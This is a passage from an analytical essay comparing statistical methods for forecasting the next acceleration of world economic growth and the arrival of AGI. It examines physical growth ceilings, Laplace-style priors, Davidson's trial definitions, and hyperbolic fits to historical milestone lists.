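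Karnofsky adapted the argument from Hanson. *The future of growth* (2017), from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, quotes Hanson's version, which assumes that the economy doubles every 15 years for ten thousand years and so grows by a factor of 10^200. The Center adds that three thousand years of such growth would be enough for every atom in the galaxy to support one person at today's standard of living. Those three thousand years contain 200 doublings, which is not far from Karnofsky's figure.

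About 47% of the Pareto model's probability lies beyond 234 further doublings, compared with 1% for the exponential. One way to correct the Pareto forecast is to remove the probability beyond that ceiling and scale the rest up to 100%. The median then falls from 175 doublings to 23, or about 460 years. The chance of a transition within two doublings rises from 5% to 9%, and within five doublings from 10% to 19%. The same correction hardly changes the exponential forecast.

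Erdil is right that the ceiling counts heavily against the Pareto model as he states it. But the repaired model's median is still twice the exponential's, and 23 doublings are physically possible in the galaxy as a whole. The ceiling rules out the far tail without showing that the hazard stays constant within the possible range.

### How firm is the ceiling?

Economic value isn't a physical substance, and several readers doubted that the number of atoms could limit it. One commenter on the forum version of *This Can't Go On* found that nearly everyone shared the intuition that one atom could not support several world economies, but noted that this doesn't prove physical limits lie below that point. Another had no strong intuition about how much wellbeing digital minds could get from a given number of atoms.

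Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, accepts that such growth is conceivable and says he never meant to prove it impossible. To show how much it would require, he imagines that the best single second of a person's life is worth as much as the whole world's output for a year. He then imagines a full year of such seconds, and a person living that year for every atom in the galaxy. At 2% growth, the economy would reach even this level in 9,150 years, or about 261 doublings. (Karnofsky's year has ten times too many seconds, but correcting it removes only about three doublings.)

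The estimate of how much value an atom can support makes very little difference to Erdil's calculation. An error of a factor of a hundred million in that estimate shifts the ceiling by only 27 doublings, and moving the ceiling from 234 doublings to 261 raises the repaired Pareto median from 23 to 24.

Lower limits on growth matter more because growth would reach them sooner. In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Murphy considers energy instead of atoms. World energy use has grown by 2 to 3% a year, and at 2.3% it increases tenfold every century. At that rate, in just over 400 years it would exceed all the sunlight reaching Earth, and waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, whatever the source of the energy. In 1,300 years, energy use would exceed the Sun's entire output.

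The economy can grow faster than its energy use, and has done so by about 1% a year. At the resulting 3% growth rate, output would double about 17 times in 400 years, far fewer than 234. Murphy doesn't expect growth to last even that long.

He also doubts that services and other activities that use few resources could keep the economy growing after energy use levelled off. If physical goods made up half of the economy at that point, and the economy kept growing tenfold every century, their share would fall to 5% after a hundred years and 0.5% after two hundred. Food and energy would become almost free, even though everyone needs them and their supply could not grow. Murphy finds this absurd because one person could then buy the whole supply and raise the price.

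Abbot, Malani and Boulanouar (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, find the waste-heat limit much less certain. Between 1965 and 2020, output per unit of power rose by 1.2% a year. If that trend continued while world population stayed constant and income per person grew at its recent rate, power use would rise by only 0.53% a year, and Earth would stay habitable for another 1,500 to 2,000 years. At that pace of income growth, there would be time for roughly 37 to 50 doublings.

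In their fuller model, where people also generate innovations, waste heat either stops growth within a few hundred years or never does, depending on plausible changes in the assumptions. They also leave out the possibility of moving power-hungry industry into space, where its heat would not warm Earth. The ceiling could therefore be from about 17 doublings to well over 200.

### Phases can also end in stagnation

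The ceiling is uncertain, and cutting off the forecast there implies that a lower ceiling would make faster growth come sooner, which can't be right. If Murphy's limit is correct and the economy has room for only 17 more doublings, deleting everything beyond that point lowers the median to 5.8 doublings in the Pareto model and 5.5 in the exponential.

A phase need not end in a transition to faster growth, because an economy that reached a ceiling could stop growing. Erdil's models mistakenly assume that every phase ends in such a transition, so removing the long waits shifts their probability to earlier transitions. Karnofsky says present growth could end in stagnation, an explosion in growth, or collapse, and only the explosion is the kind of transition Erdil is forecasting.

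A better way to use the ceiling is to leave the probabilities below it unchanged and count the probability beyond it as the chance that no transition ever comes. With a ceiling of 234 doublings, the Pareto model then gives a 47% chance of no transition, and the chance of one within two doublings stays at 5%. With a ceiling of 17 doublings, even the exponential model gives a 37% chance of no transition.

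Stagnation could also start long before the economy reaches any physical limit. *The future of growth* argues that growth may already have peaked, though it doesn't claim this is the most likely case. According to its figures from DeLong, world growth was 5.9% a year in 1965 and 3.5% in 2012, after the economy had doubled three more times. Earlier in history, three doublings had nearly always brought faster growth. The essay concludes that it is overconfident to give more than about a 90% chance that growth will ever exceed its present rate again.

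It also sketches a future in which growth peaked in 1965 and its decline is the mirror image of its rise. The economy then completes its next five doublings in 2037, 2082, 2162, 2372 and 2992. The 29% chance of a transition within five doublings in Erdil's exponential model would be spread over almost a thousand years instead of one hundred. Growth has so far held up better than this sketch implies. A straight line between its growth figures for 2012 and 2037 gives about 2.5% for 2026, while the IMF expects 3.1%.

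Stagnation is easy to add to the model, but its hazard is hard to estimate because neither of the two finished phases ended in stagnation. Suppose a transition has a known hazard of 10% per doubling and permanent stagnation has one of 5%. Including stagnation lowers the chance of a transition within two doublings only from 18% to 17%, but it lowers the chance that one ever comes from 100% to 67%. Near-term forecasts can therefore mostly ignore stagnation, but a median of 11 doublings is less reliable, and a median of 175 has very little meaning.

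### What if phases have similar lengths?

In the exponential model, the hazard stays constant if the rate is known, and in the Pareto model it falls. It cannot rise in either model, but there is some reason to think it might, because the two finished phases had surprisingly similar lengths of 8.9 and 7.5 doublings. If phase lengths were exponential, two of them would be at least this close, relative to their total, only about 9% of the time. For the Pareto model, the same comparison using logarithms gives about 3%.

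Hanson's forecast relies on this reading, which makes the hazard rise steeply once a phase reaches the usual length. By Erdil's count, industry has already outlasted both earlier phases, so on this reading the transition is overdue. Erdil's exponential model gives only a 38% chance of a transition within seven more doublings, the window in the Hanson essay that Finney reposted, and the Pareto model gives 13%.

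Suppose phases have similar lengths, following a bell curve with the average (8.2 doublings) and standard deviation (about 1) of the two finished phases. Only 3% of phases would then last beyond ten doublings, and a phase that reached ten would have a median of 0.3 doublings left, or about six years.

But two cases are too few to estimate the spread that precisely. If the forecaster allows for uncertainty about the average and the spread, as Erdil does for λ, the median rises to 2.2 doublings, or a little over 40 years. The chance of a transition is then 48% within two doublings and 70% within five. This is a rough illustration, since a bell curve allows phases of negative length, but changing the assumed hazard raises the chance of a transition in the next 40 years from 14% to about 50%.

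Hanson suggests that the hazard might rise because the number of chances to discover a new way of growing may be proportional to the size of the economy. An economy twice as large would then make twice as many attempts each year, so the hazard would double each time the economy did, and the transition would come roughly when the economy reached a certain size. But this doesn't determine that size. If the next discovery is much harder than industry was, the hazard could stay low for many more doublings.

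The similarity of the phases also depends on how Hanson divided history. It disappears if the list includes either his unnamed phase, with 3.2 doublings, or the brain phase, with about 16.

Erdil notes that phases seem to last about ten doublings, give or take a factor of two, and that an early end to the industrial phase would not be surprising from the outside. Yet he also calls a constant hazard "rather optimistic", meaning that it probably puts the transition too early. That is true if the hazard actually falls over the course of a phase, but if it rises, assuming a constant hazard puts the transition too late. He also tried a gamma distribution for the phase lengths, which allows a rising or falling hazard, and reports somewhat more pessimistic results than with the exponential, but no large difference.

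It's hard to choose between these models with only two finished phases. A 9% coincidence is mild evidence against a constant hazard, and the fact that industry has lasted more than ten doublings is mild evidence against phase lengths being tightly clustered. The exponential model is a reasonable compromise, and its median of 11 doublings should be treated as no more than that.

### How much the other choices matter

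In the exponential model, the median wait is always 0.414 times the total number of doublings observed, so adding one doubling to any of the three phases lengthens it by only about 0.4 doublings. If foragers began as 20,000 people rather than 10,000, their phase would be one doubling shorter and the median would fall from 10.9 to 10.5.

Estimates differ on how many doublings the industrial era has had so far. The figures in *The future of growth* show nine doublings between 1750 and 2012, or nearly ten by now. *Hyperbolic growth*, an essay that also uses estimates by DeLong, lists six complete doublings between 1765 and 1995 and a seventh that was taking more than 20 years, or about seven and a half by now. Using 7.5 instead of 10 lowers the exponential median from 11 to 10 and raises the chance of a transition within two doublings from 14% to 15%. The Pareto median falls more, from 175 to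 121.

Adding the 16 doublings of animal brains leaves the exponential median at 11 because two effects almost exactly cancel. The long phase slightly lowers the estimated hazard, which lengthens the wait, but a third finished phase also reduces the uncertainty about the hazard, which shortens the wait. In the Pareto model, the extra case lowers the median from 175 to 125, mainly by thinning the tail.

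The way the phases are divided has a larger effect. If Hanson's unnamed phase counts as a real one, the finished phases lasted 8.7, 7.5 and 3.2 doublings, and industry, which then begins in 1903, has had about 7.5. That makes three transitions in about 27 doublings instead of two in 26. The exponential median falls to 7 doublings, and the chance of a transition within two doublings rises to 19%.

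The prior has the largest effect within either model. Erdil's 1/λ is a standard choice, but it isn't the only way to express ignorance. One could treat all values of the hazard rate as equally likely, or all values of the average phase length. These sound equally neutral, but the first favours high rates and the second favours low ones:

| Prior | Exponential median | Exponential, within two doublings | Pareto median |
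|---|---|---|---|
| All hazard rates equally likely | 7 doublings | 20% | 54 doublings |
| Erdil's prior | 11 doublings | 14% | 175 doublings |
| All average lengths equally likely | 26 doublings | 7% | 10,200 doublings |

(For the Pareto model, the first row treats all values of α as equally likely, and the last treats all average values of ln(D + 1) that way.)

The prior has nearly as much influence as the data because the record contains only two finished phases. With twenty finished phases of about the same average length, the exponential medians under the three priors would all lie within about one doubling of one another.

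Erdil acknowledges that the results depend somewhat on the prior, especially in the tails, but thinks any standard uninformative prior is better than ignoring the outside view. His case is fairly good for the next two doublings, where the chance of a transition across all three priors is 7% to 20% under the exponential model and 2% to 7% under the Pareto model. The larger uncertainty is whether the hazard rises, because the chance would be near 50% if phases were of similar length.

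## Years, doublings or effort: what unit the wait is measured in

Erdil gets a 29% probability of a transition within five doublings by treating each doubling of the economy as another chance for growth to speed up. If he had treated each year that way instead, the same formula would have given about 0.01% for the next century. The reason is easiest to see in a much older and simpler rule, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for events the forecaster knows almost nothing about.

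### Laplace's rule and the length of a trial

Suppose S out of T trials have succeeded, and the forecaster knows nothing else. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next trial succeeds at

(S + 1) / (T + 2).

The rule follows from a prior that treats every chance of success between 0 and 1 as equally likely. In effect, the forecaster adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Laplace applied the rule to sunrises. Someone who has seen three sunrises, and knows nothing else about the sun, should put the chance of a fourth at 4/5.

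Sunrises come one per day, but many events have no natural trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquakes in ten years of records. Two seismologists, Ada and Byron, estimate the chance that the next ten years will be quiet too. Ada treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3. Byron treats each year as a trial and gets

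11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21,

or about 52%. Counting months would give 50.2%, and still finer slices bring the answer closer and closer to one half.

Ada and Byron disagree because they unknowingly started from different priors. Before looking at any records, Ada would have put the chance of an earthquake within a decade at 50%, and Byron at 91%.

Sevilla and Erdil repair the rule by dropping trials altogether. They assume that events arrive at some unknown rate λ and give it the same 1/λ prior that Erdil used for doublings, since that prior doesn't depend on the unit of time. After S events in a period of length T, it gives

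P(no event in the next t) = (1 + t/T)^(−S).

The formula depends only on the ratio t/T, so measuring both in days gives the same result as measuring both in years. Erdil's forecast from the exponential model uses this formula with S = 2 and T = 26.4 doublings.

The formula fails when S is zero, because it then gives a zero probability of an event ever happening. Sevilla and Erdil therefore recommend adding one imaginary event, which makes the exponent S + 1 for a period fixed in advance. If the forecaster starts the period at the first recorded event, that event is certain to be included, so it provides no evidence about the rate. Leaving it out of the count brings the exponent back to S.

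These conventions matter a lot when events are few. Chile had earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in 2010, 2014 and 2015. Starting from the 2010 earthquake, and without an imaginary event, Sevilla and Erdil calculated a 62% chance of another between mid-2022 and the start of 2030. Adding the imaginary event they recommend elsewhere would have raised it to 77%. With the last fourteen such earthquakes, going back to 1906, the chance is 56% without the imaginary event and 58% with it.

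The record of world growth has only two transitions, so it is more like the short Chilean record. Adding an imaginary transition to Erdil's model raises the chance of a real one within five doublings from 29% to 41%. This addition has the same effect as treating all hazard rates as equally likely.

### Forecasting from age alone

In 1993, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to forecast how long something will last from its present age. If we come across it at a random moment in its life, the fraction of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Something of age T will last more than t longer only if that fraction is below T/(T + t). The chance of this is

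T/(T + t) = (1 + t/T)^(−1),

which is Sevilla and Erdil's formula with an exponent of 1. It gives anything an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. Gott's best-known example was the Berlin Wall, which he had visited in 1969, when it was eight years old. The formula gave it a 29% chance of standing for at least another twenty years, and it stood for twenty.

For the industrial phase, Gott's method gives the same probability whether the wait is measured in years or doublings. Cold Takes dates the phase from about 200 years ago, so the chance that it ends in the next century is 100/300, or 33%. If it has had ten doublings and five more occur in the next century, the chance is 5/15, also 33%. The unit matters only when a forecast also uses phases with very different growth rates.

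Gott's formula is one version of the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last a long time more. A book that has been in print for a century will probably outlast one published last year. The philosopher Toby Ord showed in 2023 that this effect can arise even when the hazard rate is constant or rising, as long as we are unsure how high it is, although people often explain the effect by a falling rate. Erdil's exponential model, in which the hazard is constant but unknown, is an example.

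Forecasts from age alone go badly wrong when we know something else about the case. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, gives the example of someone who sees a month-old building and predicts that it will stand for another month. Most buildings last much longer than that, and this is much better evidence than the building's age. He also notes that a slightly different prior would turn "another Y years" into "another 2Y years". (Taking the median, as Gott's even chance does, it would be 3Y.)

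### The same two transitions in years and in doublings

The repaired rule solves the seismologists' problem because a decade always contains ten years. It can't settle the choice between years and doublings, because the length of a doubling has changed, from about 230,000 years among foragers to about twenty now. The table shows the rule applied to both units, assuming the next century contains five doublings.

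| Period and unit | Transitions counted | Chance in the next century | With an imaginary transition added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years since the first foragers | 2 in 2 million | 0.010% | 0.015% |
| Years since farming began | 1 in 12,000 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Doublings since the first foragers | 2 in 26.4 | 29% | 41% |
| Doublings since farming began | 1 in 17.5 | 22% | 40% |

The periods that begin with farming leave out the agricultural revolution, since the forecaster chose to start there.

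For the next century, the choice of unit affects the chance of a transition far more than the shape of the tail does. Switching from years to doublings over the whole record raises the chance nearly three thousandfold. Switching from the exponential model to the Pareto lowers the chance of a transition within five doublings only from 29% to 10%.

Counting in years also makes the estimated chance of a transition depend heavily on when the record starts. Starting with farming gives a chance about a hundred times higher than including the foragers. When the wait is measured in doublings, the same choice changes the chance only from 29% to 22%. This is reassuring, because the early forager period is the least certain part of the record.

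But a forecast in doublings depends on future growth. At 2% a year, a century would contain fewer than three doublings, and the 29% would fall to 19%.

### Which unit fits the record?

One way to compare units is to ask how surprising each would have made the past. By Hanson's dates, farming was the largest part of the economy for just under 7,000 years. When that phase began, the only finished phase had lasted 2 million years, so a forecaster counting years would have given the farming phase a 7,000/2,007,000 chance, or about 0.35%, of ending within 7,000 years. A forecaster counting doublings would have given it a 46% chance of ending within the 7.5 doublings it lasted.

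The wait could also be measured in output. If the chances to discover a new way of growing are proportional to the size of the economy, as Hanson suggests, the right measure is the total output produced during the wait.

This makes the hazard rise very quickly. In an economy that doubles at a steady pace, each doubling period produces about as much as all earlier periods together, just as 16 is about the sum of 1, 2, 4 and 8. With an exponent of 1, each doubling therefore has about a one-half chance of bringing a transition. The chance of going ten doublings without one would be one half to the tenth power, or about one in a thousand.

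That calculation makes the output unit look worse than it should, because growth did not keep a steady pace. Foragers and farmers produced for so long that their total output was enormous, and the first industrial doublings added little to it. With doubling times of 230,000, 900 and 20 years, farmers produced about 70% as much as foragers had, and industry has so far produced about nine times as much as both together. Since two phases ended before industry began, the exponent is 2, and the chance of industry lasting this long is about 0.9%.

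| Unit | Chance that farming would end so soon | Chance that industry would last this long |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 0.35% | more than 99.9% |
| Doublings | 46% | 39% |
| Total output | 41% | 0.9% |

Of the three units, only doublings make neither era's length very surprising. Counting years makes the farming era far shorter than expected, while counting output makes the industrial era far longer than expected. The choice of unit greatly changes the forecast. If the economy keeps doubling every twenty years, the output unit gives a 72% chance of a transition within the next doubling and 99.9% within a century, compared with 0.01% when counting years.

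The record supports measuring the wait in doublings, but less strongly than the table suggests. Forecasters already knew how long the phases had lasted when they chose a unit, and doublings appealed to them partly because they made the phases look alike. Foraging and farming look almost as alike when measured by total output, so the only evidence against that unit comes from the industrial phase, which is unfinished.

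A supporter of the output unit could also reply that the next way of growing is much harder to discover than industry was. But if we don't know how much harder, even to within several factors of ten, it is more natural to think that each further doubling of the total effort has about the same chance of being enough than to expect success at any particular amount. This reason for counting doublings doesn't depend on the lengths of past phases, though strictly it favours doublings of all the effort so far rather than of yearly output. Davidson develops a similar argument for AI research.

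### From growth to AGI: Davidson's four inputs

In his 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. He is forecasting a technology rather than growth, but he faces the same problem of what to count and considers several units.

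He begins with Laplace's rule. AI became a research field at a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by the end of 2020 researchers had tried for 64 years without building AGI. If each year is a trial, the chance of success in 2021 is 1/66, and the chance by the end of 2036 is about 20%.

Davidson rejects this figure because of what the rule implies about 1956. The researchers at Dartmouth should have put the chance of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten, although ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed so quickly. Having started out far too optimistic, a forecaster using the rule is still too optimistic after 64 failures. Davidson therefore replaces Laplace's fixed assumptions with four inputs:

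- The first-trial probability, which is the chance of success in the first trial. In Laplace's rule it is always one half.
- The number of virtual successes. The fewer there are, the faster the forecaster loses hope as trials fail.
- The start date, before which failures don't count.
- The definition of a trial.

With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/N and n failed trials so far, the chance of success in the next m trials is

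m / (N + n − 1 + m).

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2, which gives 16/81, or 20%. Davidson prefers N = 300, which gives 16/379, or 4.2%. Lowering the first-trial probability from 1/2 to 1/300 has the same effect as adding 298 years of failure to the record.

The first-trial probability is easy to confuse with the forecast. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to Davidson's report, mistakenly gives his first-trial probability as 4%. That value would have produced a 15% chance by 2036.

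### Where does 1 in 300 come from?

Davidson estimates the first-trial probability from several reference classes, all of which he considers fairly weak evidence. He gives the most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. His eleven successful examples took a median of 75 years. After allowing for the failures missing from that list, he settles on a 25% chance of success within the first hundred years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300.

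Each year, mathematicians have about a 1/170 chance of solving a given notable open conjecture. The data here are better, but Davidson doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He also gets an upper limit of 1/130 by assuming that two technological developments in history have transformed work and society. This limit depends on a second assumption, that such developments are more likely in years with more technological progress. If he had treated all years alike, the limit would have been far lower, as it was for transitions.

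Davidson's preferred range for the starting probability is 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036. At the low end, the forecast is nearly proportional to the starting probability, and 64 failures lower a value of 1/1000 only to 1/1064. He concludes that six decades without success are not enough to justify a very low forecast, which has to come from a prior belief that AGI is extremely hard.

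The other inputs matter less when each trial is a year. Using half a virtual success instead of one lowers the forecast from 4.2% to 3.6%, and starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises it to 4.8%.

A very early start date seems to matter much more. Counting from 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, would add almost 7,000 failed trials and cut the forecast to 0.2%. But Davidson points out that a year in the ancient world brought much less technological progress than a year does now. When he weights each year by its economic growth, the period before 1956 contains only about 220 trials, and the forecast is 2.7%. Weighting by population or by progress in the leading countries gives similar results.

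Davidson also allows for the possibility that AGI is impossible, much as a growth forecaster might allow for permanent stagnation. If a forecaster initially gives this a 20% chance, the forecast for 2036 is 7.9% with a first-trial probability of 1/50, but only 5.9% with 1/10. The higher first-trial probability produces the lower forecast because, if AGI were possible and that easy, someone would probably have built it already, so by 2020 the chance that it is impossible has risen to 67%.

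### Counting research and computing power

A calendar year is a poor measure of effort if the number of researchers keeps growing. Davidson's second definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years that people have ever spent on AI. He gets it from a standard economic model of research,

rate of progress = δ × L × A^φ,

where A is the level of the technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ says how past progress affects new research, and he takes it to be below 1. If R is the total number of researcher-years so far, the model makes A proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)). With φ = 0.5, for example, A grows with the square of R, so every 1% increase in total research raises the technology by about 2%. If each percentage step in the technology is equally likely to bring AGI, then so is each percentage step in total research.

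He rejects the simpler method of counting each researcher-year as one trial. In a growing field, this would make success very likely around one time. And if a thousand years of growing effort had failed, a forecaster would still be just as confident of success the following year. Measuring the wait for a transition in total output has the same weakness.

To set the first-trial probability, Davidson assumes that his 1/300 chance per year allows for research growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. He estimates that the number of AI researchers was growing at about 11% a year, so trials came about two and a half times as fast as in a typical field. This raises the forecast from 4% to 8%.

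His third definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power, or compute, anyone has used to develop an AI system. Compute had grown even faster than research. Its price had fallen by a factor of a hundred billion since 1956, and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million on compute for GPT-3's training run, the largest when he was writing. His central estimate with this unit combines several methods, some of which use rough comparisons with the computation done by brains or evolution.

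| Definition of a trial | Low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

(All figures are chances of AGI by the end of 2036, as Davidson estimated them in 2021. The late start for compute is the point at which enough to match a human brain first became affordable.)

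Changing the unit roughly quadruples the central estimate, a much smaller effect than the thousandfold differences in the growth forecasts. This is mainly because Davidson resets the first-trial probability for each unit, so that measuring research effort gives the same forecast as measuring calendar years for a field that grows at a typical rate. He then gives each of the three units a starting weight of 30% and assigns the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. With these weights, his overall estimate of the probability of AGI is 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

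These figures are now out of date. Davidson's cautious scenario assumed the largest training run would cost $100 million in 2036, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that. In one version of the compute model, Davidson gets a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if compute grows about 2,000-fold between 2020 and 2036, and 13% if it grows about 2 million-fold, so each tenfold increase adds about two percentage points. But increases that have already happened without producing AGI count as failed trials, and only further increases add to the forecast.

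Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his overall estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. Counting only calendar years, with the same 1/300, gives a 2.6% chance for the ten years from the end of 2026. None of these figures takes account of what AI systems can do, because Davidson deliberately left that evidence out.

### What counts as a first trial?

Critics have objected that it is unclear what a first trial, with its own chance of success, would mean. Nobody in 1956 ran an experiment that might have produced AGI that year. Inventions usually depend on earlier ones, so the chance of success stays close to zero for a long time, then rises steeply once the necessary parts exist. Ancient Greek inventors could have worked on the electric light for centuries without making one, but by the late nineteenth century there were dozens of working designs.

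Defenders of the model reply that much invention is trial and error. Thomas Edison tested thousands of plant fibres as light bulb filaments, and each fibre had about the same chance of working as the last. But his search came at the end of a long development, after others had already made electric lights that were too expensive or burned out too soon. It is therefore a good example of constant chances over a few years, but not over the whole history of an invention.

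Davidson accepts that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic. In Appendix 12, which defends his framework, he argues that the forecast doesn't depend on that assumption. One can forget about trials and treat the model as a probability distribution over the total time or effort that AGI will take. The forecast then depends mainly on how likely success is within, say, the first hundred years and how fast the probability falls off after that. He expects that switching to any other reasonable distribution that agrees on these two points would change the forecast for 2036 by less than a factor of two.

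He tests this with a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, which makes early success very unlikely. Keeping the chance of AGI within the first hundred years at 25%, he gets 4.2% by 2036 with one achievement, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. The forecast rises because the model moves probability from the early years, which have already passed, to later ones.

The reply deals with the objection about trials fairly well. The number 1/300 is easier to judge as a 25% chance of success within a century than as the chance of building AGI in 1956. But Davidson calls his argument "not conclusive", and it works only if the forecaster has no idea how many achievements are missing. Under Laplace's original rule, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% if one achievement is missing, and 0.8% if three independent ones are.

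## Extrapolating the shrinking intervals between transitions

Erdil's models treat the length of each phase as a random draw, so the order of the phases doesn't matter. Other forecasters think the order is the most important fact in the record. They list the major transitions by date, notice that each interval is a roughly constant fraction of the one before, and add up all the future intervals this pattern implies. This infinite series has a finite sum, so the method gives a date by which infinitely many transitions would have happened.

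### Adding up the remaining intervals

Suppose the last interval on the list was d years long, and each interval is r times as long as the next. The next transition then comes after d/r years, another follows d/r² years later, and so on. As long as r is greater than 1, the total is

d/r + d/r² + d/r³ + … = d/(r − 1).

If the last interval was 100 years and r is 2, the remaining intervals are 50, 25, 12.5 years and so on, and they add up to 100 years.

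According to Roodman, the French philosopher François Meyer was perhaps the first to propose such a law of acceleration, in 1947. His evidence from human history was four dates that marked upswings in development: 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. Meyer explained the acceleration by appealing to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, an explanation Roodman calls pseudoscientific. The dates still make a good worked example, but the forecast that follows is a new calculation, not one Roodman attributes to Meyer.

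The intervals between transitions are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years. On average, each interval is 2.47 times as long as the next (the square root of 3,950/650). At that ratio, the next interval should last 264 years, which puts the next transition in 2014. All the remaining intervals together would last 444 years, so the transitions would converge on 2194.

World growth did not change phase around 2014. The limit also moves a long way if one of the four dates is wrong by a century:

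| Date moved | Limit if a century earlier | Limit if a century later |
|---|---|---|
| 4500 BCE | 2184 | 2203 |
| 550 BCE | 2203 | 2184 |
| 1100 CE | 2329 | 2077 |
| 1750 CE | 1977 | 2429 |

Hanson's two models give dates more than a century apart for when industry became the largest part of the economy, so an error of a century is not large here.

### Lists that start with the galaxy

Four dates are very few, so later authors made longer lists by including events from before human history. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, collected 302 dates from 13 lists of important events. The sources included Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, the Encyclopaedia Britannica and a Nobel-winning biochemist. Modis made one of the lists himself because, of the other 12, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century. He grouped the dates into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the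 Internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used all of these milestones except the Big Bang in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He expected a "singularity", an extreme acceleration of technology, around 2045. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov independently compiled 20 turning points, from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc. He calculated that each interval was 2.67 times as long as the next and that the series reached its limit in 2004.

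Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted the same curve to both lists. For each event, he divided one by the number of years until the next event, which gives a rate of events per year. He then looked for the limiting date t* that best fitted

rate = C / (t* − t).

This is the constant-ratio pattern in another form. If C is 2, each interval takes up half of the time left before the limit, so each is half as long as the one before. Korotayev found a C of 2.05 and a limit of 2029 for the Modis–Kurzweil list, and a C of 1.89 and a limit of 2027 for Panov's.

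Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, fitted the two lists again without taking logarithms and got 2058 ± 18 years for Modis's list and 2016 ± 3 years for the other. They counted Modis's dates back from 2020, but Modis had counted from 2000, so the date for his list should be about 2038.

| List | Events | Fitted by | R² | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
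| Modis | 28 | Modis, constant ratio | – | about 2020 |
| Modis–Kurzweil | 27 | Korotayev | 0.9989 | 2029 |
| Modis–Kurzweil | 27 | Bellina and colleagues | – | about 2038 |
| Panov | 20 | Panov | – | 2004 |
| Panov | 20 | Korotayev | 0.9991 | 2027 |
| Panov | 20 | Bellina and colleagues | – | 2016 |

(R² is the share of the variation that the curve accounts for. The first limit is the sum of the intervals that Modis forecast.)

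Kurzweil called the pattern exponential, but Korotayev objects that an exponential curve never reaches infinity at a finite date. In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, Korotayev (2025) fitted an exponential curve to the calendar dates and got an R² of only 0.28. Their disagreement is partly about which variable to put on the horizontal axis. If the intervals shrink by a constant ratio, the rate of milestones rises exponentially with the number of milestones so far and hyperbolically with the date.

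The ratio might be constant because new things come from combining old ones, as Bellina and colleagues assume. A set of n elements has about 2^n combinations, so adding one element doubles the number. If each combination is equally likely to lead to something new, the next milestone should take half as long. In their fits, each milestone raises the rate by 67% on one list and 84% on the other, somewhat less than a doubling.

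### Why the fit is so good

The R² of 0.999 is weak evidence for a law of history, because this method makes such a high value very easy to get. Each interval is part of the time left before the limit, so the two quantities Korotayev compares are bound to shrink together. The time left also falls from ten billion years to less than a hundred, and on a logarithmic scale that wide, even large errors look small. At the first mammals, for example, the rate is about 50% above the fitted curve. If each interval were a random 30% to 80% of the remaining time, R² would still be about 0.998.

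The fit also barely constrains the limiting date. Moving the limit from 2029 to 2010 or 2058 lowers R² only from 0.9989 to about 0.9988 or 0.9987. An event two million years ago is practically the same distance from all three dates, so the choice among them depends on the last few milestones.

One way to test the method is to cut the Modis–Kurzweil list off at earlier milestones and apply the formula used for Meyer's dates:

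| Last milestone included | Next one forecast | Next one on the list | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek democracy and Buddha, about 440 BCE | 702 | 560 | 1678 |
| Fall of Rome and the zero, 560 | 1017 | 1461 | 1403 |
| Renaissance, 1461 | 1887 | 1775 | 2270 |
| Industrial Revolution, 1775 | 1922 | 1900 | 2050 |
| Modern physics, 1900 | 1958 | 1950 | 2008 |
| Nuclear energy and DNA, 1950 | 1973 | 1995 | 1993 |
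| Internet and genome, 1995 | 2016 | – | 2035 |

The average ratio stays between 2.11 and 2.18, but the limit moves by centuries. The list up to the fall of Rome puts the limit in 1403, before the next milestone happened. Forecasts of the next milestone have been much better since the Industrial Revolution, with errors of 8 to 22 years. However, Modis chose these milestones knowing what came after them, so this isn't a real record of successful forecasting.

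### Choosing the milestones afterwards

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made a similar list of major developments since modern humans left Africa and showed that they fit intervals that halve each time and converge on 2040. He then argued against the list, warning that he might notice only the events that fit because he was born in 1963 and would very much like to live to see the convergence.

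He also imagines a historian in 1525, for whom the great recent events were Western printing around 1444, the rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years after that. The second interval is half the first, and continuing that pattern puts the limit 24 years after the Reformation, in about 1540.

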